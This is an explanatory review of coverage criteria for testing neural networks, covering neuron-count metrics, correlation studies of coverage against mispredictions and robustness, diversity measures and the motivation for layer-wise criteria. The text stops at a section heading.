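# Layer-wise and distribution-aware coverage criteria for testing neural networks

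## Test suites, layers and neuron coverage

A coverage criterion for neural networks defines what a set of test inputs must exercise inside a network, which makes it possible to measure how much a given set has exercised. Software engineers have used such criteria on ordinary programs for decades, and since 2017 they have tried to apply the idea to networks that classify images, steer cars or process text. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) collects 89 papers on this work. The first criteria counted neurons, the small computing units that make up a network. Later ones, called layer-wise, score the joint output of a whole layer of neurons. Researchers disagree about how much either kind of score reveals about a test suite.

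### Coverage in ordinary software

A test suite is the set of inputs on which testers run a system. For an ordinary program, the simplest coverage criterion is statement coverage, which requires every statement to run at least once. If a program has 200 statements and a suite runs 150 of them, the suite's statement coverage is 75%, and none of its tests could expose a bug in the other 50.

A coverage criterion is one or more complete and unambiguous rules that set test requirements for a suite. This is Ammann and Offutt's textbook definition, which *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) cites. A test requirement is something specific that a test must exercise, such as one statement. A suite satisfies the criterion when at least one test meets each requirement, and its coverage level is the share of requirements met. *Introduction to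 Software Testing*, a set of lecture slides by Johnson-Matthews (2024), illustrates this with jelly beans that come in six flavours and four colours. Someone who eats a lemon, a pistachio, a pear and a tangerine bean has covered four of the six flavours (67%) and all four colours (100%), so the same suite can correctly have different coverage levels under different criteria.

Testers use such scores to judge a test suite, to decide when to stop testing, and to find statements that have not yet run so they can write tests for them. As an example of a stopping rule, *DeepGauge* (Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2018) cites a European space-software standard that requires 100% statement coverage at two critical levels. Fuzzing automates the search for new tests. A program randomly mutates existing inputs, keeps the mutants that raise the score, and mutates those in turn until coverage reaches a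 target or the budget runs out.

Satisfying a coverage criterion does not prove that a program is correct, because a statement can run without error on one value and fail on the next. Zhu, Hall and May (1997) conceded in *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy*, a survey of two decades of such criteria, that the exact relationship between satisfying a criterion and having a correct program was still unclear.

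Statement coverage is close to useless for a neural network, because the network's code performs the same arithmetic whatever the input. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) found in *DeepXplore* that, for most of the networks they tested, a single randomly picked input ran 100% of the code but activated fewer than 10% of the neurons. The values computed inside the network do change with the input, so a useful criterion has to concern those.

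### What a network computes

A trained classifier is a function that takes an input, such as the pixel values of an image, and returns a probability for each possible label. Its answer is the label with the highest probability. It computes these probabilities in stages called layers, each made up of neurons. In the simplest design, each neuron multiplies every number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and applies a non-linear function to the sum. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0.

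A neuron might have weights 0.5 and −1 and bias 0.2. If the previous layer outputs 2 and 0.4, the sum is 0.5 × 2 − 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.8, and ReLU leaves it at 0.8. If the previous layer outputs 1 and 1.5, the sum is −0.8 and the neuron outputs 0. A neuron's activation is its output for a given input. Training sets the weights and biases automatically from labelled examples, so reading the source code does not reveal the network's rules.

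For one input, a layer of four neurons produces four activations, which form a vector such as (0.8, 0, 2.1, 0). This vector is a point in a space with four axes, one per neuron, so a test suite of 10,000 images becomes a cloud of 10,000 points in each layer's space. A space with hundreds of axes is hard to picture, so in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021; conference version 2023) built a small network for handwritten digits with a layer of only two neurons and plotted the points. When they trained the network as a classifier, the points for each digit gathered in a separate region with its own shape and density. When they trained the same architecture on the same images to generate a requested digit, the points for different digits were mixed together.

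### Six ways to count neurons

Neuron coverage (NC), which Pei and colleagues introduced by analogy with statement coverage, is the share of neurons that at least one test input pushes above a threshold. For a suite $T$, a set of neurons $N$ and a threshold $t$,

$$\mathrm{NC}(T,t)=\frac{|\{n\in N:\ \exists x\in T,\ \mathrm{out}(n,x)>t\}|}{|N|}.$$

(The formula in *DeepXplore* has "for all" in place of "there exists", which would demand that every input activate the neuron. The surrounding text shows that this is a slip, and Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, print the version above.)

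Ma and colleagues added five finer criteria. Three of them use each neuron's lowest and highest activation on the training data. K-multisection neuron coverage (KMNC) divides the range between them into k equal sections per neuron and measures the share of sections that at least one test input reaches. Neuron boundary coverage (NBC) measures the share of regions outside these ranges that the test suite enters, counting one region below each neuron's minimum and one above its maximum. Strong neuron activation coverage (SNAC) is the same measure for the upper regions only.

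The remaining two criteria rank the neurons within each layer by activation. Top-k neuron coverage (TKNC) is the share of neurons that are among the k most active in their layer for at least one input. Top-k neuron patterns (TKNP) is the number of distinct combinations of top-k neurons, taken over all layers at once, that the suite produces, and is not expressed as a percentage. Ma and colleagues call both layer-level criteria, but like the others, they reduce activations to discrete states and count them. Here, the two states are being in the top k or outside it.

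Here is a made-up layer of four ReLU neurons, A to D, and its activations for four inputs. Suppose that every neuron's activation ranged from 0 to 4 on the training data.

| Neuron | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0 | 0.5 | 4.6 |
| B | 0 | 1.4 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 2.1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.2 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 1.1 | 0 |

With a threshold of 0, input 1 activates A and C, so NC is 2/4. Input 2 adds B and input 3 adds D, so NC reaches 4/4 after three inputs. For KMNC with k = 4, each neuron has the sections 0–1, 1–2, 2–3 and 3–4, 16 in total. Input 1 covers the lowest section of A, B and D and the third section of C, so KMNC is 4/16. Input 2 adds the second section of B and the lowest of C. Input 3 adds only the second section of D, bringing KMNC to 7/16.

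| Score so far | After input 1 | After input 2 | After input 3 | After input 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NC (threshold 0) | 50% | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| KMNC (k = 4) | 25% | 37.5% | 43.75% | 43.75% |
| NBC | 0% | 0% | 0% | 12.5% |
| SNAC | 0% | 0% | 0% | 25% |
| TKNC (k = 1) | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| TKNP (k = 1) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

No test after input 3 can change NC. Input 4 drives neuron A above its highest output on the training data, which NBC and SNAC count but NC and KMNC do not. NBC can never exceed 50% in this layer. A ReLU neuron cannot output less than 0, and the training data already reached 0, so half of NBC's requirements are infeasible, like unreachable code. For KMNC, one input lands in at most one section per neuron, so with k = 1,000 a suite of 100 images cannot score above 10%.

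Real networks behave much like the toy one. Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, ran the standard 10,000-image test sets through LeNet-1, a very small digit classifier, and ResNet20, a deeper classifier for colour photographs. At threshold 0, NC was 100% for both. At threshold 0.75, it was 23.81% for LeNet-1 and 13.99% for ResNet20. Pei and colleagues offer 0 only as an example, and a score that depends so heavily on the tester's choice of threshold is an awkward basis for deciding when to stop testing.

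Still, discrete states have advantages. Kim and colleagues point out that a state stays covered once a test has covered it, so adding tests can never lower the score. The five criteria that are percentages also have a maximum of 100%, which provides at least a nominal stopping point.

### What counts as a fault, and as diversity

A higher value for any of these scores is supposed to indicate a better test suite, which usually means one that finds more faults or has more diverse inputs. Papers define both "fault" and "diverse" in several ways.

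In ordinary software, a fault is a defect in the program, which Zhu and colleagues distinguish from an error, a wrong output. This distinction is blurred for neural networks, where some authors use "fault" to mean a misprediction, an input that the network gets wrong. A classifier with 98% accuracy mispredicts 200 of 10,000 test images, but it would be odd to say that it has 200 bugs.

Others mean an adversarial example, an input altered slightly so that the network misclassifies it. Yang and colleagues use "adversarial example" and "failed test case" as synonyms. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026), a study of coverage on language models, defines a suite's error-revealing capability by its sensitivity to such inputs. Adversarial examples are easy to produce in bulk because an algorithm can search for them using the network's gradients (how much a small change in each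 pixel would change the output). The number in a suite depends mostly on what the testers chose to run.

In the sense closest to the ordinary one, a defect is something wrong in how people built the network. Ma and colleagues list incorrect training data, incomplete training data and a faulty training procedure. Usman and colleagues include a digit classifier trained on poisoned data, meaning data that someone has tampered with. It classified 98.63% of the ordinary test images correctly but only 10.38% of the poisoned ones, so the ordinary test set gave almost no sign of the problem. Experimenters can also plant a defect on purpose, creating an altered copy called a mutant. A test suite "kills" the mutant when the defect shows in the test results.

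A test suite can expose many failures without revealing any mistake the developers made. If the developers of a driving network forgot to include night photographs in its training data, a suite of thousands of adversarial daytime images would produce many failures but never reveal the omission. An experiment that finds coverage rising with adversarial examples therefore doesn't establish whether coverage also rises as more of the developers' defects are found.

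A test suite can also be diverse in one sense but not in another. Adding random noise to one photograph of a cat a thousand times produces images with different pixels but the same meaning. A suite with images of all ten digits is more diverse in meaning than one with a thousand images of the digit 1, even if a different person wrote each 1. Ren and colleagues separate the diversity of the inputs' categories from the diversity of their distribution and test for each. Diversity can also refer to how widely the activations scatter in a layer's space. Coverage criteria already measure more or less this, so showing that a criterion tracks it would be close to circular. It is more informative to test whether scatter in the activations correlates with variety in meaning. Kim and colleagues warn against assuming that it does, arguing that coverage "cannot be equated to diversity".

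### Neurons that vary together

Yuan and colleagues object to neuron counting regardless of these choices. They argue that the analogy between neurons and program statements fails in two ways.

The analogy between statement coverage and neuron coverage (NC) fails because activations are continuous. A statement either runs or does not, but a neuron that NC counts as inactive at a threshold of 0.5 may still send 0.4 to the next layer and affect the answer. The analogy works best with ReLU at a threshold of 0, where an inactive neuron contributes nothing, but that is also where NC rises fastest. In the two-neuron classifier, images of the digit 1 alone brought NC on those two neurons to 100%, so images of the other nine digits could not raise it.

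Counting neurons one by one also fails because activations in a layer are correlated, and the layer's output depends on their combination. Yuan and colleagues give the example of rotating the cloud of points for the digit 7 by 90 degrees. The layer would then respond to 7s quite differently, yet they expect the counting criteria to give the same score. That is a little loose for KMNC, since rotating a cloud usually changes the values each neuron takes. A simpler example supports their point. If one suite of four inputs puts a pair of neurons at (1, 1), (1, 1), (3, 3) and (3, 3), and another puts them at (1, 1), (1, 3), (3, 1) and (3, 3), each neuron outputs 1 twice and 3 twice in both suites. The NC, KMNC, NBC and SNAC scores are therefore identical, although the first suite produces two distinct layer outputs and the second produces four.

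Using more sections per neuron would address the complaint about continuity but require more test inputs. No number of sections would distinguish the two suites just described, because the difference between them does not appear in any single neuron. Ren and colleagues write all coverage criteria in one general form, which divides the network into units, applies a function to the activations each unit produced on the suite, and adds up the results. NC uses the neuron as the unit and a threshold test as the function. To capture differences that single neurons miss, Yuan and colleagues proposed using the whole layer as the unit and replacing the threshold test with a measure of how widely the layer's activations spread and vary together.

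## Correlation studies of neuron coverage and of diversity measures

Yuan and colleagues' objection shows that neuron counting can miss a difference between two suites, but not that the difference matters to a tester. Researchers have mostly approached that question with correlation studies, in which they assemble many test suites, compute the coverage of each, measure an outcome such as the number of mispredictions, and check whether suites with higher coverage do better on it. Several groups ran such studies, or similar ones, between 2019 and 2022. For neuron-count criteria, they mostly found weak relationships or none, and some were negative.

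The usual statistic is Spearman's rank correlation, which compares orderings and ignores the raw values. For each of $n$ suites, let $d$ be the difference between its rank by coverage and its rank by outcome. If there are no ties,

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

The result is 1 when the two orderings agree completely, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and close to 0 when they are unrelated. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage*, call a correlation weak below 0.4, moderate from 0.4 to 0.7, and strong or extremely strong above that.

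### Why suite size has to stay fixed

Larger test suites activate more neurons and contain more inputs that the network gets wrong. Coverage and mispredictions will therefore rise together across suites of different sizes, even if coverage carries no information about faults. All six suites in this made-up example consist of randomly chosen images.

| Suite | Images | NC | Mispredictions |
|---|---|---|---|
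| A | 100 | 62% | 11 |
| B | 100 | 63% | 8 |
| C | 100 | 65% | 10 |
| D | 400 | 97% | 41 |
| E | 400 | 98% | 38 |
| F | 400 | 99% | 40 |

Across all six suites, the squared rank differences sum to 12, so ρ = 1 − 72/210 ≈ 0.66, a moderate correlation. Within the three small suites ρ is −0.5, and it is the same within the three large ones. The positive correlation comes only from suite size, which a tester can measure by counting the images.

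Chen and colleagues pointed out that the experiments that had introduced several of the criteria lacked a control for the number of test inputs. The experimenters had measured the coverage of a set of natural (unaltered) inputs, added an equal number of adversarial examples, and taken the rise in coverage as evidence that the criterion responds to adversarial examples. Chen and colleagues repeated the comparison with a control. For ResNet-20, 5,000 natural images had a KMNC of 58.53%. Adding 5,000 adversarial examples raised it to 63.83%, but adding 5,000 more natural images instead raised it to 64.50%.

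If testers use coverage to decide when to stop, part of its benefit is that it makes them collect more inputs, and comparing suites of equal size leaves that benefit out. But a target of 10,000 images would have the same effect without measuring anything inside the network, so a coverage criterion is worth computing only if it works better than counting inputs.

### One test suite and a hundred networks

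The earliest of the large studies kept the test suite constant and varied the network. In *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019) trained 25 image classifiers from four architecture families, 14 on the handwritten digits of MNIST and 11 on CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs in ten categories. They attacked each network with three algorithms, added the adversarial examples to its training data, and retrained it, which gave them 75 more networks.

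For all 100 networks, they computed coverage on the original test images and estimated robustness, meaning resistance to small adversarial changes. One of their estimates, the CLEVER score, approximates a lower bound on how much an input must change to alter the network's answer, so a higher score is better. They also used the global Lipschitz constant, which limits how far the output can move for a given change in the input, so a lower value is better. The whole experiment took more than 6,100 GPU hours.

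They measured correlation with Kendall's τ, which is the share of network pairs that two measures order alike minus the share that they order oppositely. NC had a negative correlation with the CLEVER score, between −0.16 and −0.29, and no significant correlation with the Lipschitz constant. On MNIST, no other criterion correlated significantly with any robustness measure. On CIFAR-10, KMNC and TKNC correlated negatively with the CLEVER score. Only SNAC had a positive correlation, which was also low.

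This is evidence against the idea that networks on which a suite reaches higher coverage are more robust. It's less clear how much it bears on using coverage to rank suites, because every network received the same suite. The equivalent in ordinary software would be to run one test suite on 100 different programs and check whether the programs with higher statement coverage had fewer bugs. Programmers who use coverage to improve a test suite do not rely on such a correlation.

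Pooling different networks can also cause the problem that suite size caused in the toy example. Architecture can affect both coverage and robustness, so a correlation across four families may differ from the correlation within each. Dong and colleagues found that the GoogLeNet networks, which tend to have wide layers, often gave correlations of the opposite sign from the simpler LeNet and VGG networks, especially for the properties of the attacks.

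For each retrained network, they then correlated the coverage gained by adding adversarial examples to the test set with the robustness gained by retraining. No criterion showed a positive correlation, and TKNC correlated negatively with the CLEVER scores on CIFAR-10. The researchers offer a reason that would apply even if coverage measured test quality perfectly. A programmer can fix a bug that a test reveals without changing the rest of the program, but retraining alters the whole network and in effect produces a new one. A good test suite may therefore not lead to a better network.

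### Equal-sized suites with adversarial examples mixed in

Chen and colleagues correlated the coverage of test suites with the share of adversarial inputs in each suite and, separately, with the share of inputs that the network got wrong. They used nine networks, including two that drive cars and one that recognises spoken words, and built 500 suites for every combination of network, attack algorithm and suite size (100, 500 or 1,000 inputs). Each suite contained a randomly chosen share of adversarial inputs, and the rest were natural. Both measures gave nearly the same results for these mixed suites. The experiments ran for more than six months on four parallel processes.

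Besides five neuron-count criteria, the study included two versions of surprise coverage, which compares test inputs with the training data. The likelihood-based version (LSC) estimates the density of the training inputs' activation vectors at one chosen layer. A test input scores high if its activation vector falls where that density is low. The testers divide the range of scores into 1,000 sections, and LSC is the share of sections that the test suite reaches. Since the score depends on a vector of activations, LSC is more like a layer-wise criterion than like NC, although it is still computed by counting sections.

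These are some of the Spearman correlations with the share of adversarial inputs, for test suites of 1,000 inputs. The FGSM attack changes every pixel by a small fixed amount in the direction that increases the network's error. C&W searches for the smallest possible change. "Patch" blocks part of the camera image, "light" changes its brightness, and CTCM alters a sound recording.

| Network | Attack | NC | TKNC | KMNC | SNAC | LSC |
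|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 (digits) | FGSM | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.14 | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| LeNet-5 (digits) | C&W | −0.10 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.91 |
| ResNet-20 (CIFAR-10) | FGSM | −0.34 | 0.07 | −0.33 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| ResNet-20 (CIFAR-10) | C&W | −0.26 | −0.20 | −0.49 | 0.14 | 0.68 |
| VGG-19 (ImageNet) | C&W | 0.25 | −0.07 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| Dave (driving) | Patch | 0.19 | 0.12 | −0.03 | 0.53 | 0.99 |
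| Dave (driving) | Light | −0.86 | −0.88 | −0.43 | −0.65 | 0.96 |
| Chauffeur (driving) | Patch | 0.27 | −0.98 | −0.99 | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| DeepSpeech (speech) | CTCM | −0.79 | −0.96 | −0.51 | 0.19 | 0.80 |

The correlations for the neuron-count criteria range from almost perfectly negative to strongly positive. KMNC had a negative correlation in 13 of the 29 combinations of network and attack, and a moderate or stronger positive correlation in only one. SNAC was the best of the five, with five moderate or stronger positive correlations and three negative ones. A tester who didn't know the sign for a particular network and attack would learn little from the score.

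SNAC's success also seems partly due to the crudeness of the attack. On ResNet-20, its correlation was 0.72 for FGSM but 0.14 for C&W. Chen and colleagues explain that FGSM doesn't try to keep the altered input close to the original, so its inputs more easily push neurons beyond their highest activation on the training data, which is what SNAC counts.

The large negative values are harder to dismiss than the small ones because they mean that coverage did change with the adversarial inputs, but in the wrong direction. One possible reason is that blocking or relighting images makes the network's responses to them more alike, in which case a lower score could correctly reflect a less diverse suite. Mixed suites have a related problem, since a suite that is half natural and half adversarial may well be more varied than a suite of either kind alone. If so, a criterion that tracked variety perfectly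 would peak near the even mix, and its rank correlation with the share of adversarial inputs would be close to zero. This experiment is therefore a fair test of the proposers' claim that coverage rises with adversarial inputs, but a poor test of whether it rises with diversity.

LSC did much better. It had moderate or stronger positive correlations on five of the nine networks, and above 0.9 on LeNet-5 for every attack. Chen and colleagues conclude that comparing test inputs with the training data is more promising than recording which parts of the network the inputs reach. However, LSC failed on all three networks trained on harder image datasets (CIFAR-100 and ImageNet). It is also sensitive to the upper limit above which testers discard an input as irrelevant, and nobody knows how to choose that limit. When the researchers lowered it to exclude the top tenth of scores, the FGSM correlation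 fell from 0.91 to 0.08 on LeNet-5 and from 0.71 to −0.86 on ResNet-20.

They also built suites from natural inputs alone, which is closer to what most testers do, and correlated coverage with the share of mispredictions. Of 61 combinations of network and criterion, 45 had no significant correlation, 13 had a weak positive one and three had a negative one. The correlation for LSC on LeNet-5 fell from 0.91 to 0.12.

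Chen and colleagues attribute this to the small number of natural inputs that the networks get wrong. LeNet-5 classifies 98.68% of its test images correctly, so a random suite of 1,000 contains about 13 mispredictions, give or take four, which leaves hardly any variation for coverage to track. That explanation doesn't cover VGG-19, which gets about 35% of ImageNet wrong and for which no criterion exceeded 0.19. But its suites also have similar error rates, because they are random samples of equal size from one pool. A suite of 1,000 contains about 353 mispredictions, with a standard deviation of only about 15, so nearly all the suites have error rates between 32% and 38%. With 500 suites per setting, the study was large enough to rule out anything beyond a weak correlation within this narrow range, but it doesn't show whether coverage would distinguish suites that differ more.

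### Pushing coverage up

A correlation across existing test suites doesn't show what happens when someone tries to increase coverage. Harel-Canada and colleagues (2020) tested this directly in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* According to Yang and colleagues, Harel-Canada's team added a term that rewards higher neuron coverage to projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that repeatedly adjusts an image's pixels to increase the network's error. The extra term made the attack worse at generating adversarial examples.

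This is stronger evidence against NC than a correlation near zero, because if high NC marked inputs that expose errors, rewarding it should have helped the attack, or at least not harmed it. However, PGD already optimises for errors directly, and almost any second objective will compete with the first. A term that rewarded greener images would probably have weakened the attack too. The result therefore shows that NC is a bad guide for someone who has the network's gradients and wants adversarial examples, but it doesn't show whether NC would help someone looking for other kinds of fault.

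Yang and colleagues replicated an earlier study by Yan and colleagues of whether inputs that raise coverage are useful for retraining. They used four image datasets, including satellite photographs with higher resolution than the images in the original study. DeepHunter, a testing program, altered training images at random, for example by rotating or blurring them. The researchers then added the altered images that the network misclassified and that increased coverage to the training data. Repeating this produced a series of training sets, each containing the previous one and covering at least as much. They retrained the original network on each set and computed 11 measures of quality, all based on how the network handles adversarial examples.

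None of the measures improved steadily as coverage rose, and the researchers conclude that quality does not improve with coverage. This conclusion is somewhat hasty, because a measure could trend clearly upward despite a few dips, and the study gives no correlation coefficients. However, the training sets grew along with their coverage, which gave coverage the same unearned advantage that suite size gives it in other experiments, and the measures still did not improve steadily.

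Their second experiment has a better control. The researchers compared networks retrained on misclassified images that increased coverage with networks retrained on misclassified images that did not. Since every image in both groups fooled the network, any difference should come from coverage. They found no significant difference on any of the 11 measures, with p-values from 0.079 to 0.487. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if coverage had no effect. Researchers usually require less than 0.05.)

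These p-values do not prove that there is no effect. Several are not far above the usual cutoff, and a larger experiment might have found a small effect. The procedure also did not force the two groups to contain the same number of images. But an advantage large enough to justify computing coverage for every candidate image should have been easier to see. Yang and colleagues note similar doubts about ordinary software, where some studies have found that code coverage is not a strong indicator of how effective a test suite is.

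### Diversity measured outside the network

If coverage is a stand-in for diversity, testers could try to measure diversity directly. Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021) compared the two approaches on six dataset-network pairs in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*. To measure diversity without using the network under test, they pass each image through VGG-16, a separate network already trained on a large collection of photographs, and treat its activations after the last convolutional layer as features that describe the image's content.

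The measure that did best was geometric diversity. Put the features of a suite's images in a matrix $V$, with one row per image and one column per feature, each scaled to run from 0 to 1. Then

$$G(S)=\det(VV^{\mathsf T}),$$

which is the squared volume of the shape that the rows span. For two images, the shape is a parallelogram. If their features are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the determinant is 1 × 1 − 0 × 0 = 1. If their features are (1, 0) and (1, 0.1), the images are nearly the same, the parallelogram is very thin, and the determinant is 1 × 1.01 − 1 × 1 = 0.01.

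A new image multiplies the score by the squared distance between its feature vector and the space that the other images already span. A duplicate is at distance 0, so one repeated image makes the whole score 0, and the researchers remove duplicates first. The score is also 0 whenever a suite has more images than features. For larger suites, they propose taking features from the deepest layer of VGG-16 that has enough of them. And because the distance can be less than 1, adding a different image can lower the score, so it only makes sense to compare suites of the same size. (In practice, they use the logarithm, since the determinant itself can be too large for a computer to represent.)

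Their other two measures were the standard deviation of each feature, combined into one number, and normalized compression distance, which is based on how well the images' features compress together. To check that the scores track variety in meaning, the researchers built suites of 100 images with between one and ten categories. Geometric diversity rose with every added category, and the standard deviation rose with a few dips. The compression measure barely changed, with averages between 0.9895 and 0.9913, and took about an hour to compute per suite, so they dropped it.

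#### Counting faults as clusters

This study also used a different outcome, the number of faults that a test suite finds. Aghababaeyan and colleagues argue that counting mispredictions is misleading because many of them have the same cause, just as 50 crashes of a program can come from a single bug. They therefore collected every image that a network got wrong, in both the training and test data, and described each by its VGG-16 features, true category and predicted category. After reducing the dimensions of these descriptions, they used the HDBSCAN algorithm to find dense clusters and treated each cluster as one fault. For LeNet-5 on MNIST, 9,270 mispredicted images produced 85 clusters. A suite finds a fault if it contains at least one image from that cluster.

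To test whether the clusters correspond to real causes, they retrained two networks on the original training data plus 85% of the images in one cluster, then tested them on the remaining 15%, repeating this for each of the ten largest clusters. A 12-layer CIFAR-10 network had misclassified all of the held-out images before retraining. Afterward it classified 66.64% of them correctly on average, but only 27.74% of the images in other clusters. For ResNet20, the figures were 69% and 29.80%. This is decent evidence that images in a cluster share something that retraining can address, though the improvement on other clusters means that the faults are not fully separate.

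#### The correlations

For each network and each of five suite sizes (100, 200, 300, 400 and 1,000), the researchers drew 60 random suites of natural images and correlated each score with the number of faults. The table below summarises the results for four of the network-dataset pairs: the 12-layer network on CIFAR-10, LeNet-5 and LeNet-1 on MNIST, and LeNet-4 on a dataset of clothing images. Each average is the simple mean of a measure's 20 coefficients.

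| Measure | Lowest ρ | Highest ρ | Average ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric diversity | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.31 |
| Standard deviation | 0.03 | 0.34 | 0.18 |
| TKNC | 0.00 | 0.36 | 0.17 |
| KMNC | −0.13 | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| NC | −0.22 | 0.29 | 0.09 |
| NBC | −0.30 | 0.32 | 0.06 |

Geometric diversity was the only measure with a consistent relationship with faults. Its correlations were all positive and nearly all significant, whereas the coverage criteria had only occasional significant correlations, which changed with suite size. For LeNet-1, NBC had a correlation of −0.30 with faults at 100 images and 0.32 at 200, both significant. LSC, which had done well with adversarial inputs, had no significant correlation at any size on three of these four pairs. That matches what Chen and colleagues found on natural inputs, so the two studies disagree less about LSC than their conclusions suggest. LSC is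 good at detecting inputs unlike the training data, and suites of ordinary test images contain few of those.

Aghababaeyan and colleagues write that geometric diversity "far outperforms" the coverage criteria, which is true of its consistency. But its average correlation of 0.31 is weak on Chen and colleagues' scale and corresponds to about a tenth of the variation in the suites' ranks. With 60 suites, a measured value of 0.3 is also compatible with a true value from roughly 0.05 to 0.5, so no single comparison with a criterion such as TKNC means much, and the case for geometric diversity depends on the same pattern appearing 20 times.

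A more serious worry is that the comparison favours geometric diversity by construction. Geometric diversity measures spread among VGG-16 features, and the faults are clusters of images described mostly by those same features. A suite that is more spread out in that space might reach more clusters regardless of how the tested network behaves. To address part of this problem, the researchers clustered all the test images, including correctly classified ones, and found that suites reaching more of these general clusters did not reach more fault clusters (the correlations ranged from −0.27 to 0.17). This rules out one way the result could be an artefact, but the coverage criteria still use the activations of one network while the faults come largely from the features of another. Defining the clusters with activations from the tested network or a third network would show how much this matters.

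The results depend on how a fault is defined. In preliminary experiments, the researchers correlated the same kinds of scores with the misprediction rate and found no significant correlation for either coverage or diversity. Geometric diversity predicts how many clusters a suite's errors fall into, but not how many errors the suite contains. This is sensible for a diversity measure, since a suite of 300 near-identical failures isn't diverse, but it counts as fault detection only if each cluster is accepted as a fault.

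The researchers also report that coverage did not correlate with diversity in their suites. For ordinary images at a fixed size, this seems to undermine the usual defence of neuron-count criteria, which is that they at least reward variety, even if variety is an imperfect guide to faults.

Geometric diversity has no maximum, so a tester can't use it to decide when to stop. Input distribution coverage, which Dola and colleagues proposed, also describes the inputs rather than the tested network, but it returns to counting requirements. It uses a generative model, a network that learns to produce inputs like those in a dataset from a short list of numbers. The possible lists make up the model's latent space, and each number can be treated as a feature of the input. The criterion measures how many combinations of features a suite contains. For example, three features with four ranges each give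 48 pairs of ranges to cover. One image covers three pairs, so a suite needs at least 16 images to cover them all. Requiring combinations addresses the complaint that neuron counting treats each neuron separately, but the score depends on how well the generative model's features match the differences that matter to the tester.

### From random suites to layer-wise scores

Taken at face value, these studies are evidence against the neuron-count criteria. On natural inputs, with suites of equal size, those criteria had little or no consistent relationship with mispredictions or clusters of mispredictions. The strongest results in favour of any coverage criterion came from suites containing adversarial examples.

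However, the natural-input experiments compare random suites, and few testers would choose a criterion to rank those. They would use it to find out that a suite lacks night photographs, or to choose between a carefully assembled suite and a carelessly assembled one. These differences are much larger than those between two random draws from the same test set, so a criterion could miss the small differences and still be adequate for detecting the large ones. It could also do well on random suites and then fail when someone optimises for it.

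None of these studies computed NLC, and those of Dong and Chen and colleagues predate it. The closest thing to a test of NLC is the standard deviation measure in Aghababaeyan and colleagues' experiment. Like NLC, it scores how far activations spread across a test suite. Unlike NLC, it takes the activations from VGG-16 instead of the tested network and ignores how pairs of features vary together. Its average correlation with faults was 0.18, lower than geometric diversity's and about the same as TKNC's.

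The researchers also point out that this score can be higher for a suite with fewer distinct feature values, a weakness that could affect other scores based on variance. For example, if four images have values of 0, 0, 1 and 1 on some feature and another four have 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1, the standard deviation is 0.5 for the first suite and about 0.37 for the second.

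## How layer-wise criteria measure the spread of activations

Yuan and colleagues score layers because a network passes its activations forward one layer at a time, and each neuron in the next layer responds to a combination of them. The two suites that neuron counting could not distinguish can therefore affect the next layer differently. Neurons A and B were always equal in the first suite, at 1, 1, 3 and 3, but the second suite also put them at (1, 3) and (3, 1). Suppose a ReLU neuron in the next layer has weight 1 for A, weight −1 for B and no bias, so it outputs A − B when that is positive and 0 otherwise. It outputs 0 for every input in the first suite, but 2 for the input at (3, 1) in the second.

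The example is only a limited objection to neuron counting, because NC would still distinguish the suites one layer later, where the A − B neuron activates for only one of them. Each neuron in a later layer responds to one combination of the neurons before it. But these are only the combinations that training happened to produce, and NC records only whether the result passed a threshold.

Yuan and colleagues also argue that a network works by approximating distributions, such as the separate clouds of points that the digits formed in their two-neuron classifier. If so, a criterion should describe the cloud that a test suite produces.

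Counting could in principle be extended to combinations of neurons. Ren and colleagues describe one such criterion, combinatorial testing coverage, which treats each neuron as on or off and counts the joint states that a test suite reaches. A layer of 512 neurons has 130,816 pairs with four states each, or about 523,000 requirements, and triples bring about 178 million. Ren and colleagues left this criterion out of their experiments because the computation it requires grows too quickly. A covariance matrix for the same layer has 262,144 entries, regardless of how finely the neurons' outputs are divided.

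### Eight requirements

Yuan and colleagues set out eight requirements for a coverage criterion. They phrase the second and eighth as preferences and the others as things a criterion should do.

1. It should describe a neuron's continuous output precisely, instead of reducing it to states such as active and inactive.
2. It should preferably capture correlations between neurons, because the neurons in a layer process the input's features jointly.
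3. It should analyse how a layer's outputs are distributed, because each layer's job is to approximate a distribution.
4. It should take density into account. Common inputs make activations bunch together, and a point in a sparse region may indicate rare or abnormal behaviour. KMNC gives a section the same credit whether one input or a thousand land in it.
5. It should be able to use knowledge extracted from the training data, which reflects how the network learned these distributions.
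6. It should consist of matrix operations, which deep learning software and graphics processors (GPUs) perform fastest.
7. It should be cheap to update. A fuzzer needs a new score after every mutated input, and recomputing it from the whole suite each time would be slow.
8. It should preferably have no hyperparameters, meaning settings that the tester must choose, such as NC's threshold or the number of sections in KMNC.

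According to Kim and colleagues, NLC is the only criterion to date that satisfies all eight requirements. This is weaker evidence for NLC than it might seem, because the same people wrote the list and designed the criterion. Several older criteria meet some of the requirements. KMNC, NBC and SNAC use training data, and NC is fast and easy to update. A tester might also want a score that has a maximum and never falls when tests are added, or a requirement that concerns defects, but the list includes none of these.

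### From one neuron to the whole network

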